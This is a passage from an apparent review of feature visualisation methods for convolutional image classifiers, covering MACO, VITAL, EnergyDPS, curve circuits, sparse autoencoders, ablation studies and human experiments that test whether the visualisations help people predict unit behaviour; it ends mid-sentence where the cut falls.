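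Fixed magnitudes can also hide what a unit does. For example, a row of four pixels, measured relative to average brightness, might combine a slow wave of magnitude 1 with a fast wave of magnitude 0.1. The slow wave can be 1, 0, −1, 0 or a shifted version of it, and the fast wave can be 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 or its negative. A unit with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 responds only to the fast wave. The highest activation that MACO can reach is 0.4, for example with the image 1.1, −0.1, −0.9, −0.1. A person looking at this image would mostly see the slow wave, which adds nothing to the activation.

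To reduce irrelevant material, MACO averages the gradient at each pixel over the whole search and makes pixels with a small average transparent in the final image. This can remove an unimportant background, but it cannot separate two waves that cover the same pixels, like those in the example.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. They point out that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer.

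### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution as those of real reference images. This replaces maximising activations, where the search can keep raising its score by repeating the same pattern across the image.

The comparison uses sort-matching. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the generated image gives the activations (5, 1, 4, 0). Two reference photographs give (0, 2, 6, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0).

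1. Sort each reference list from low to high, which gives 0, 0, 2, 6 and 0, 0, 0, 4.
2. Average the sorted lists, which gives 0, 0, 1, 5.
3. Hand out these values by rank. The generated image's highest activation, 5, gets the target 5. The next highest, 4, gets the target 1, and the other two get 0. In the original order, the targets are 5, 0, 1, 0.
4. Average the squared differences between activations and targets: (0 + 1 + 9 + 0) / 4 = 2.5.

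Most of this loss comes from the activation of 4, where the image contains a second copy of the pattern that is too strong compared with the photographs. The gradient therefore mainly weakens that copy. VITAL sums such losses over several layers and adds small L2 and total variation penalties.

Sorting discards the location of each activation. Görgün and colleagues blame the matching for a loss of local detail and for unrealistic structure in some images, such as one of a Persian cat.

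For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. These patches may share a background that is irrelevant to the unit, so VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts at the chosen unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the earlier units that contributed to it. In one example, a channel responded strongly to the background of an animal photograph but had almost no relevance to a unit that detected ears. An activation of 5 with a relevance of 0 counts as 0, so the background does not affect the match.

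VITAL normally leaves relevance out for class images. When Görgün and colleagues included it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that is easier for people to understand and one that is more faithful to the network's reasoning.

The standard class images have a further weakness as explanations, because their loss does not include the class score. The photographs are chosen by label, and the earlier layers supply the activations to match. The weights the final layer uses to distinguish "agaric" from every other class have no effect on the image.

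### What the recognition scores measure

Görgün and colleagues tested whether each network assigned the generated images to the intended class. They also gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. The table shows the results for three convolutional networks, as percentages.

| Network | VITAL, same network | MACO, same network | VITAL, CLIP | MACO, CLIP | Real photographs, CLIP |
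|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.90 | 29.43 | 66.62 | 12.87 | 69.11 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.97 | 66.07 | 63.53 | 7.20 | 65.66 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.93 | 9.20 | 58.70 | 9.33 | 70.64 |

MACO did much better in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of its images for a ResNetV2. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the network, image size and settings were different, but they suggest that MACO's scores depend heavily on how researchers run it.

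VITAL's near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes the logits from those averages. An image that perfectly matched the references in that layer would have their average channel values, and therefore their average logits. Since the network classifies most photographs of a class correctly, it would very probably do the same for this image.

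Görgün and colleagues also showed how insensitive the accuracy score is. When they added 20 images from outside the class to the references, material from those images visibly degraded the visualisations. Accuracy on ResNet50 still stayed at 99.93%, while recognition by CLIP fell from 66.62% to 47.30%.

The CLIP score detects this damage, but it measures whether another model can recognise the class, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a network identified wolves by the snow around them, a faithful image for "wolf" might show only snow, and CLIP would probably not label it "wolf". A picture of a typical wolf would score higher and hide the fault. DeepInversion, an earlier method that maximises the class score directly, reached 100% accuracy on ResNet50 but only 29.90% with CLIP, so the two scores measure different things.

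A test on 90 hidden units of ResNet50 is more informative because it measured each unit's own activation. Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. Their score, the area under the curve, is the chance that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than a real image from that set. It was 0.56 for VITAL and 0.26 for MACO, so VITAL's images activate hidden units strongly even though the method does not maximise activation. The score does not show which parts of an image cause the activation. People also found VITAL's images easier to interpret, but this is again evidence of plausibility.

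### Reweighting the distribution of natural images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* turns the trade-off into an explicit optimisation problem. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) its activation. The goal is a new distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation is at least m:

minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E[s(x)] ≥ m

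The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the values must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β controls how strongly activation counts, and a higher target m requires a higher β. Suppose there are only three images, with activations of 0, 1 and 2 and natural probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

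| β | Probabilities of the three images | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.19, 0.71 | 1.62 |

Raising β shifts probability smoothly towards images with higher activations. A fixed cut-off keeps only images above a set activation, such as 1, and a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples. The paper proves that, for the same average activation, the smooth solution is never further from p than the cut-off solution.

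Under this formula, the prior alone determines the relative probability of two images with the same activation, whatever the value of β. A background that has no effect on the unit will therefore appear as often as it does in natural images with the same activation. If tennis balls usually appear on courts, most images for a unit that responds only to the ball will include a court.

Nobody has a formula for p(x) over real photographs, so the method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model as a substitute. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like, measures the activation of that estimate, and adds a nudge in the direction that raises it:

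xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢ β ∇s(x̂₀)

Here x′ᵢ₋₁ is the image after ordinary noise removal, x̂₀ is the estimate of the finished image, ∇s is the gradient of the unit's activation on x̂₀ with respect to the current noisy image, and ζᵢ is a step size. This adjustment only approximates the correction needed to sample exactly from q, but it works for any unit without further training. *DiG-IN* (2023) had already used guided diffusion to show subtle differences between four neurons that all responded to some kind of water.

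The experiments targeted features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, using a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model that, according to *DINOv3* (2025), learns from images alone, without human labels. On 100 random features, the average activation was 16.20 for EnergyDPS and 16.51 for MACO, but EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO. EnergyDPS therefore produced better-looking images at almost the same activation. Comparing both activation and image quality is more useful than measuring appearance alone, although the QualiCLIP score doesn't take into account what DINOv3 computes.

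The result still depends on the prior. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, the QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48. They concede that even a broad prior favours natural-looking images and may miss unnatural patterns that affect the network.

In another experiment, they guided the search towards both a DINOv3 feature and a text description of a great white shark. As they strengthened the text guidance, the match with the description rose from about 4 to 41 and the content of the images changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. A realistic image with a high activation can therefore contain a great deal that the feature does not require.

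## What have these images revealed about convolutional networks?

Some of the first findings about deep units came from a method that starts with a photograph instead of random noise. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced a strong activation back to the pixels that had caused it. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and then reversed the network's operations. Max pooling discards the position of the largest number in each block, so they recorded those positions during the forward pass. For example, pooling reduces a block with the rows [1 3] and [2 0] to 3, and the reverse step puts the reconstructed value in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. They then set negative values to zero, applied the layer's filters in reverse, and moved down to the next layer until they reached the image.

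Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of each channel in this way and compared the projections with the original photo patches. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

The projections also exposed two faults in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer filters responded to very coarse and very fine patterns but to little in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by taking samples too far apart. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the first layer's stride of 4, reduced it to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 pixels wide to 7. The correct label was missing from the five highest-scoring classes for 18.2% of validation images in the original network and 16.5% in the new one. The stride and filter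 size may not account for the whole gain, because the new network also had more connections between channels in its later layers.

Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square across photographs. When the square covered the region that appeared in a projection, the channel's activity fell sharply, so the projection had identified the right part of the picture. But the experiment also showed that the channel with the strongest response need not matter most to the network's decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the output depended mainly on a dog.

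### From edges to objects

In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer channels to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer channels responded to parts of objects, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The lower layers settled after a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

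GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, shows a similar progression. The examples in the table come from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019).

| Layer, from early to late | Examples of what units respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d1 | Edges at particular angles |
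| conv2d2 | Small concentric curves |
| mixed3b | Larger curves, simple textures |
| mixed4a | Spirals, object boundaries, three-dimensional shapes |
| mixed4c | Eyes, leaves, water, cars |
| mixed5b | Combinations close to the output classes |

Sand and water, for instance, appear separately in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single pattern of activations combines them.

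Part of this progression follows from the architecture, because early units receive input from too small an area to respond to a whole dog. The categories also depend on human judgement. For example, one unit in mixed4a looks like an upward-curve detector that also responds, oddly, at two other angles. The natural images that activate it strongly suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

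Other units did not fit any category researchers had expected. Some in GoogLeNet's early layers respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by these units, but now think they help find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

Images generated to maximise a class score have raised suspicions about what a network learned. In *Inceptionism*, the blog post that introduced DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images this way for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The images are good evidence that arms raised the class score, but they don't establish that the network needed an arm to recognise a dumbbell, and the post reports no test with a dumbbell on its own.

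### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Feature Visualization* includes a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several different features, at number 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer. When the search included a diversity term, it produced cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these images shared a feature and concluded that they did not. The unit responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars.

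Polysemantic units make a network much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues also found evidence of how units come to respond to unrelated things. One unit in the layer mixed4c apparently responds only to cars. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

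For example, suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each unit is activated by three of them. If "dog" activates the first two units, the layer's activations for a dog are (1, 1, 0, 0). A unit in the next layer with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 outputs 2 for a dog and, after the ReLU, 0 for each of the other five features.

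This only works when the features appear one at a time. If "car" activates the last two units, a picture with both a dog and a car gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and the dog detector outputs 0. Cars and dogs seldom appear together in the training photographs, so mixing them may cause few errors.

A direction is a particular mixture of the activations in a layer. In the example, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) stands for "dog", though no single unit does. Activation maximisation works for directions as well as units. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a unit for black and white images to a unit for mosaics produced a black and white mosaic. Random directions also often gave interpretable images, though less often than single units did. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and in 2017 researchers had almost no idea how to choose the meaningful ones.

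### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer one way to find meaningful directions. Each feature they learn corresponds to a direction, and the few active features together rebuild the layer's activations. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied this to the layers mixed4a to mixed4e. The two steps are

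z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the image, z is the list of feature strengths and x′ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Other versions, such as the one in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), penalise the total strength of the features instead of fixing k.

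For the four-unit layer above, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have six features, each with a direction of length 1, such as (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) for "dog". If the biases are zero, the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) give a strength of 1.41 for "dog", 0.71 for the four features that share one unit with it, and 0 for "car". If k is 1, the autoencoder keeps only "dog", and multiplying its direction by 1.41 gives back (1, 1, 0, 0).

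Bozoukov set k to 32 and used 16 times as many features as the layer had channels, so a layer with 512 channels had 8,192 features. Each autoencoder trained on about a billion lists of activations, taken from the ten positions in each photograph where the activations were strongest overall. Most of the other positions showed background. Skipping them saves computing, but the autoencoder could then miss features for backgrounds such as snow.

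Many of the features that Bozoukov found in mixed4b responded to animals facing left or right, or standing on one side of the picture. To trace a feature's effect on the next layer, Bozoukov ablated the activations most closely related to it and looked for the largest change there. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b led to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The synthesised images for these features were often too abstract to interpret alone, so Bozoukov also relied on natural exemplars. The paper presents selected examples and does not measure how many of the features can be interpreted.

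In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. Some units that nobody had been able to interpret turned out to help represent interpretable features, including curve detectors missing from the earlier unit-by-unit inventory.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

A feature helps explain a decision only if it affects the output. Olah and colleagues trace these effects through the weights, and "circuit" is their term for a group of features and the weights between them.

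In a convolutional layer, the connection from one channel to another is a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity at a position in the earlier channel raises the later unit's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The car detector in mixed4c responds to windows at the top of its area and wheels at the bottom. The invented weights below follow the same pattern in a grid with only three rows.

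| Position | Weight from the window channel | Weight from the wheel channel |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 2 |

Suppose each channel outputs 1 wherever its object appears, and the car detector has a bias of −3. A car with windows above its wheels gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. A house with a window at the top and no wheels gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, which also becomes 0. The weights therefore make it possible to predict how the unit will respond to untested pictures.

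GoogLeNet's weights need some preparation before they can be read this way, because many of its layers first reduce the number of channels and then apply a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps to get one grid for each pair of channels. This calculation ignores a ReLU between the steps.

A larger circuit detects dogs' heads across several layers. One set of units responds to heads facing left, a mirror-image set responds to heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. This structure surprised Olah and colleagues because the network could have learned a simpler detector that ignored the arrangement of eyes, snout and fur.

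These circuits explain how the network computes a feature, but not how it gets from features to class scores. Those remaining steps are difficult to explain because, for example, the car detector's signal passes into units that mainly respond to dogs.

### Testing the curve detectors

Researchers have tested ten curve detectors in mixed3b more thoroughly than any other such units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to study them for a week but spent months. Much of their work focused on one unit, 3b:379.

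Activation maximisation produced a curve every time, even with the diversity term. But a maximised image shows only what activates the unit most strongly, and the unit might also respond weakly to something else. Many of the natural images that activated it most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well, and the images with the strongest activations nearly always contained a curve in the expected orientation.

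It was less clear whether curves reliably activate 3b:379 strongly. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves would produce a weak activation or none, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute partly to labelling errors. They also measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's total output. For example, if a unit outputs 10 for each of 90 images and 500 for each of two others, the 90 images contribute 900 and the two contribute 1,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

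Cammarata and colleagues think that much of the remainder also came from curves, but ones too faint for the labeller to notice. They found these curves by visualising which units in the previous layer had influenced 3b:379. This is a weaker check than the blind labelling because some of those units are themselves curve detectors, so a visualisation might contain curves even where the photograph has no real curve.

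Drawings gave the researchers more control over the input. Simple drawn curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes in colour made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the angle into an arc. When they rotated natural examples, the activation of one unit fell while that of the unit for the next orientation rose. But the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

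Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how curve detection works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-set units responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is particularly good evidence, because a wrong account would probably have produced units that behaved differently. Together, the tests make a strong case that the units detect curves, but they don't measure how much curves matter in recognising any class.

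### Predicting which edits change a classification

Carter and colleagues used feature visualisation to link combinations of units to classes, and called the result an activation atlas.

1. Run a million photographs through GoogLeNet and record the activations of one layer at one random position in each.
2. Arrange these lists of activations on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
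4. Use activation maximisation to make an image for each average.
5. Estimate how much each cell supports each class, by multiplying every activation by the gradient of the class's logit and adding the results.

For two units with activations of 2 and 1, and gradients of 3 and −1, multiplying each activation by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. This is only a linear approximation, except in the final layer before the logits.

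To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted the images by which class each supported more. One image that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled both a shark's teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would push the classification towards "shark". When they pasted one into the corner, the label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

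The atlas suggested other edits too. An image that supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel" also strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because air tanks and locomotives are both round, shiny and metallic. Noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan", though less strongly, and adding them to a picture of a frying pan had a smaller effect.

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five photographs. When the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph, the rate rose to about one in two. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that they weren't merely covering up evidence for the original class.

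They had picked these patches by hand and tested only one network, and comparing other pairs of classes did not lead to edits that worked. Patches optimised directly to fool a network also do so far more reliably. Even so, people found these edits by interpreting the visualisations, and would have had little reason to try a baseball otherwise. The test doesn't establish that the edits worked through the feature shown in the atlas, which researchers can only check by changing the inside of the network.

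### Removing single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units one at a time to see whether those with a clear preference for one class mattered most. They measured the preference, called class selectivity, as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all others. A unit that averages 9 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

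Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important to a network's overall performance than unselective ones. In a convolutional network for small images, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so removing selective channels did less damage on average. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They warned that activation maximisation might therefore mislead, because it concentrates on what single units respond to most.

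They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features, which considerably limits the warning. A curve detector responds to curves in clocks, cups and wheels, so it would have low class selectivity even if it detected curves perfectly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that ablating a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by 0.06 points.

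Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest change will be fairly large partly by chance, but chance would not explain why the affected classes matched the units' natural exemplars so well. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

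The two sets of results are compatible. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weak but significant correlation, of magnitude about 0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the greatest damage to any one class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. A clear visualisation is therefore a reason to test a unit's influence, but it does not establish that influence.

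Ablating one unit can also underestimate its role when other units duplicate it, just as deleting "terrible" had no effect on a review that also contained "awful". *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can only test whether a trained network relies on selective units, not whether it needed to learn them. To test the need for them, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks could do without class selectivity and sometimes performed better. But a network that could have learned to work without a bed detector may still depend on the one it has, and an explanation of its decisions has to describe the network that was actually trained.

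More recent work changes the influence of whole directions. *SALVE* used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for churches in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and then edited the final layer's weights:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution to the channel that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the edit. When α is 2, a contribution of 0.1 shrinks the weight to 80% of its value, and a contribution of 0.5 sets it to zero. Suppressing the church feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes.

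A second feature responded to tower-like shapes, both on churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy for churches, probably because the network could still use cues such as stained glass. A feature can therefore be active in two decisions but matter much more to one of them.

### Images that drive real neurons

Activation maximisation has also produced images that activate chosen parts of the brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a network's activations to predict the responses of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, and generated images that activated those neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to people. They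 used about 78,000 numbers from Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, to predict brain activity recorded by fMRI while people watched film clips, then generated images to maximise the predicted response of each of five brain regions. Images for a region that responds to faces contained eyes and mouths, and images for a scene region resembled streets and buildings. When two people viewed the images in a scanner, four of the five regions in each person responded most to the images made for them, but the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one for the other. Images based on four people also activated the intended regions in four others, with significant results in three of the five regions. The scans confirm that the model's predictions hold for images unlike any photograph, but fMRI averages over many thousands of neurons, so the scans don't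 show what any single neuron responds to.

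## Do the images help people predict a network's behaviour and find its faults?

A visualisation can look informative without helping people predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) set a prediction task with right and wrong answers. They studied channels of GoogLeNet and made their synthetic images with the procedure from *Feature Visualization*.

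### One trial of the task

One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a channel, and the other side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. These 18 reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs. Two new photographs appear between the two sets, and the participant has to choose the one that strongly activates the channel.

Suppose the strongly activating images show thin spokes spreading from a centre, while the others show flat areas of colour. The new photographs show a bicycle against a wall and a bowl of soup. Most people would choose the bicycle. They click a number beside it, from 1 ("not confident") to 3 ("very confident"), and then see whether they were right. Psychologists call this a forced choice, because participants have to pick one even if they have no idea. Someone who guesses every time will be right about half the time.

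Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

### Synthetic images against natural exemplars

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural exemplars, and scored close to chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with natural exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

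These percentages are easier to interpret if we assume that a person either knows the answer or guesses, and that half of the guesses are right. An accuracy of p then means knowing the answer in a share 2p − 1 of the trials. Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with natural exemplars. Participants learned a good deal about the channels from the synthetic images, but they learned more from the natural exemplars, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

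The second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. With all 18 images, it rose to 72% and 91%, a much larger gain for natural images.

Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones either, although an experiment with ten people could easily miss a modest difference.

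Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since participants were matching them with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly need to cover how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it doesn't show how people reached their answers. If a channel responds to stripes and all nine exemplars show zebras, a participant who believes the channel detects animals will still correctly choose a new photograph of a zebra. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how.

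### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond, which photographs often fail to do. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task in which isolating the cause should help.

Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered, and chose the copy that activated the channel more. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. For example, if the channel responds to birds' heads and the photograph shows a bird on a branch, the square might cover the head in one copy and part of the branch in the other. The right answer would be the copy with the covered branch.

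The experiments involved 323 crowd workers and the two lead researchers. The main comparison had 50 crowd workers in each of five groups, and each group saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 68% |
| Natural exemplars, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or exemplars blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66–67% |
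| None | 60% |

People scored above chance without references because they could guess which part of a photograph mattered. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have been correct in 63% of trials, as would always choosing the copy whose covered area had less variation. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in 20% of trials without references and 36% with synthetic images.

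Every kind of reference image helped, but none was significantly better than another. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably does not explain the low scores. Natural exemplars lost their large earlier advantage in this task, which suggests that part of it came from people matching whole scenes. Matching scenes does not help when both pictures show the same one.

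The task is limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of the feature, or cover other things as well. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, and it varied widely between channels. A more precise intervention might reveal an advantage for synthetic images, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that they help people understand causes better than photographs do.

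### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and there are reasons to expect its successors to be easier to interpret. A larger network could give each feature its own unit instead of mixing several in one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more of the same features people use.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the original forced-choice task. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs, others from 400 million captioned images. They picked 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. Their published dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which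 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% on every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. Natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did in every network tested with both. Synthetic images worked considerably better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but natural exemplars were still far more helpful.

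Researchers had developed the method for generating synthetic images mainly on GoogLeNet, which could put newer networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but not every other setting. This possible disadvantage cannot explain why the results with natural exemplars also showed no benefit from scale, because natural exemplars do not depend on the method.

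They then made the task harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions. The reference images stayed the same, but the new photographs no longer came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When they came from the 99th percentile, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with natural exemplars also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th percentile.

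These results considerably weaken the case that people had understood the units. People had learned to recognise what produces the strongest activations, but could predict much less about the ordinary range, where most images fall. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

Strong and moderate activations might reflect different behaviour, which would make the references irrelevant to the harder photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes a difference in behaviour less likely but does not rule it out, because a polysemantic unit could respond strongly to cats and moderately to cars and still have a smooth combined distribution.

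### The studies that favour MACO and VITAL

These experiments tested synthetic images made with the older Fourier method. Two newer methods, MACO and VITAL, have done better in studies by their own developers. MACO fixes the strength of each wave in the image, and VITAL matches the activations that real photographs produce.

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a version of the covered-square task and analysed the answers of 174. Each participant saw images from the Fourier method, MACO images with or without the transparency mask, or no reference images. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

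The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with masked MACO images as with no images, and about 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. Someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 3 to 2, and doubling these gives 3 to 1, or 75%. MACO also did significantly better than the Fourier method, which was not significantly better than no images. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

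This is good evidence that MACO images convey something useful, but all the units were in the output layer and stood for classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli". A participant who recognised a peacock in the generated image only had to choose the copy in which more of the peacock was visible. The study had no group that saw natural exemplars instead, and a few photographs of peacocks might have worked just as well.

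Fel and colleagues ran a pilot study with 42 people, placing the squares as in the 2021 experiment. Participants without reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often fell on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object.

They excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Such scores can come from misreading the instructions or from consistently following a misleading cue, so the exclusions may have removed some people whom the images misled.

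For VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to do three things:

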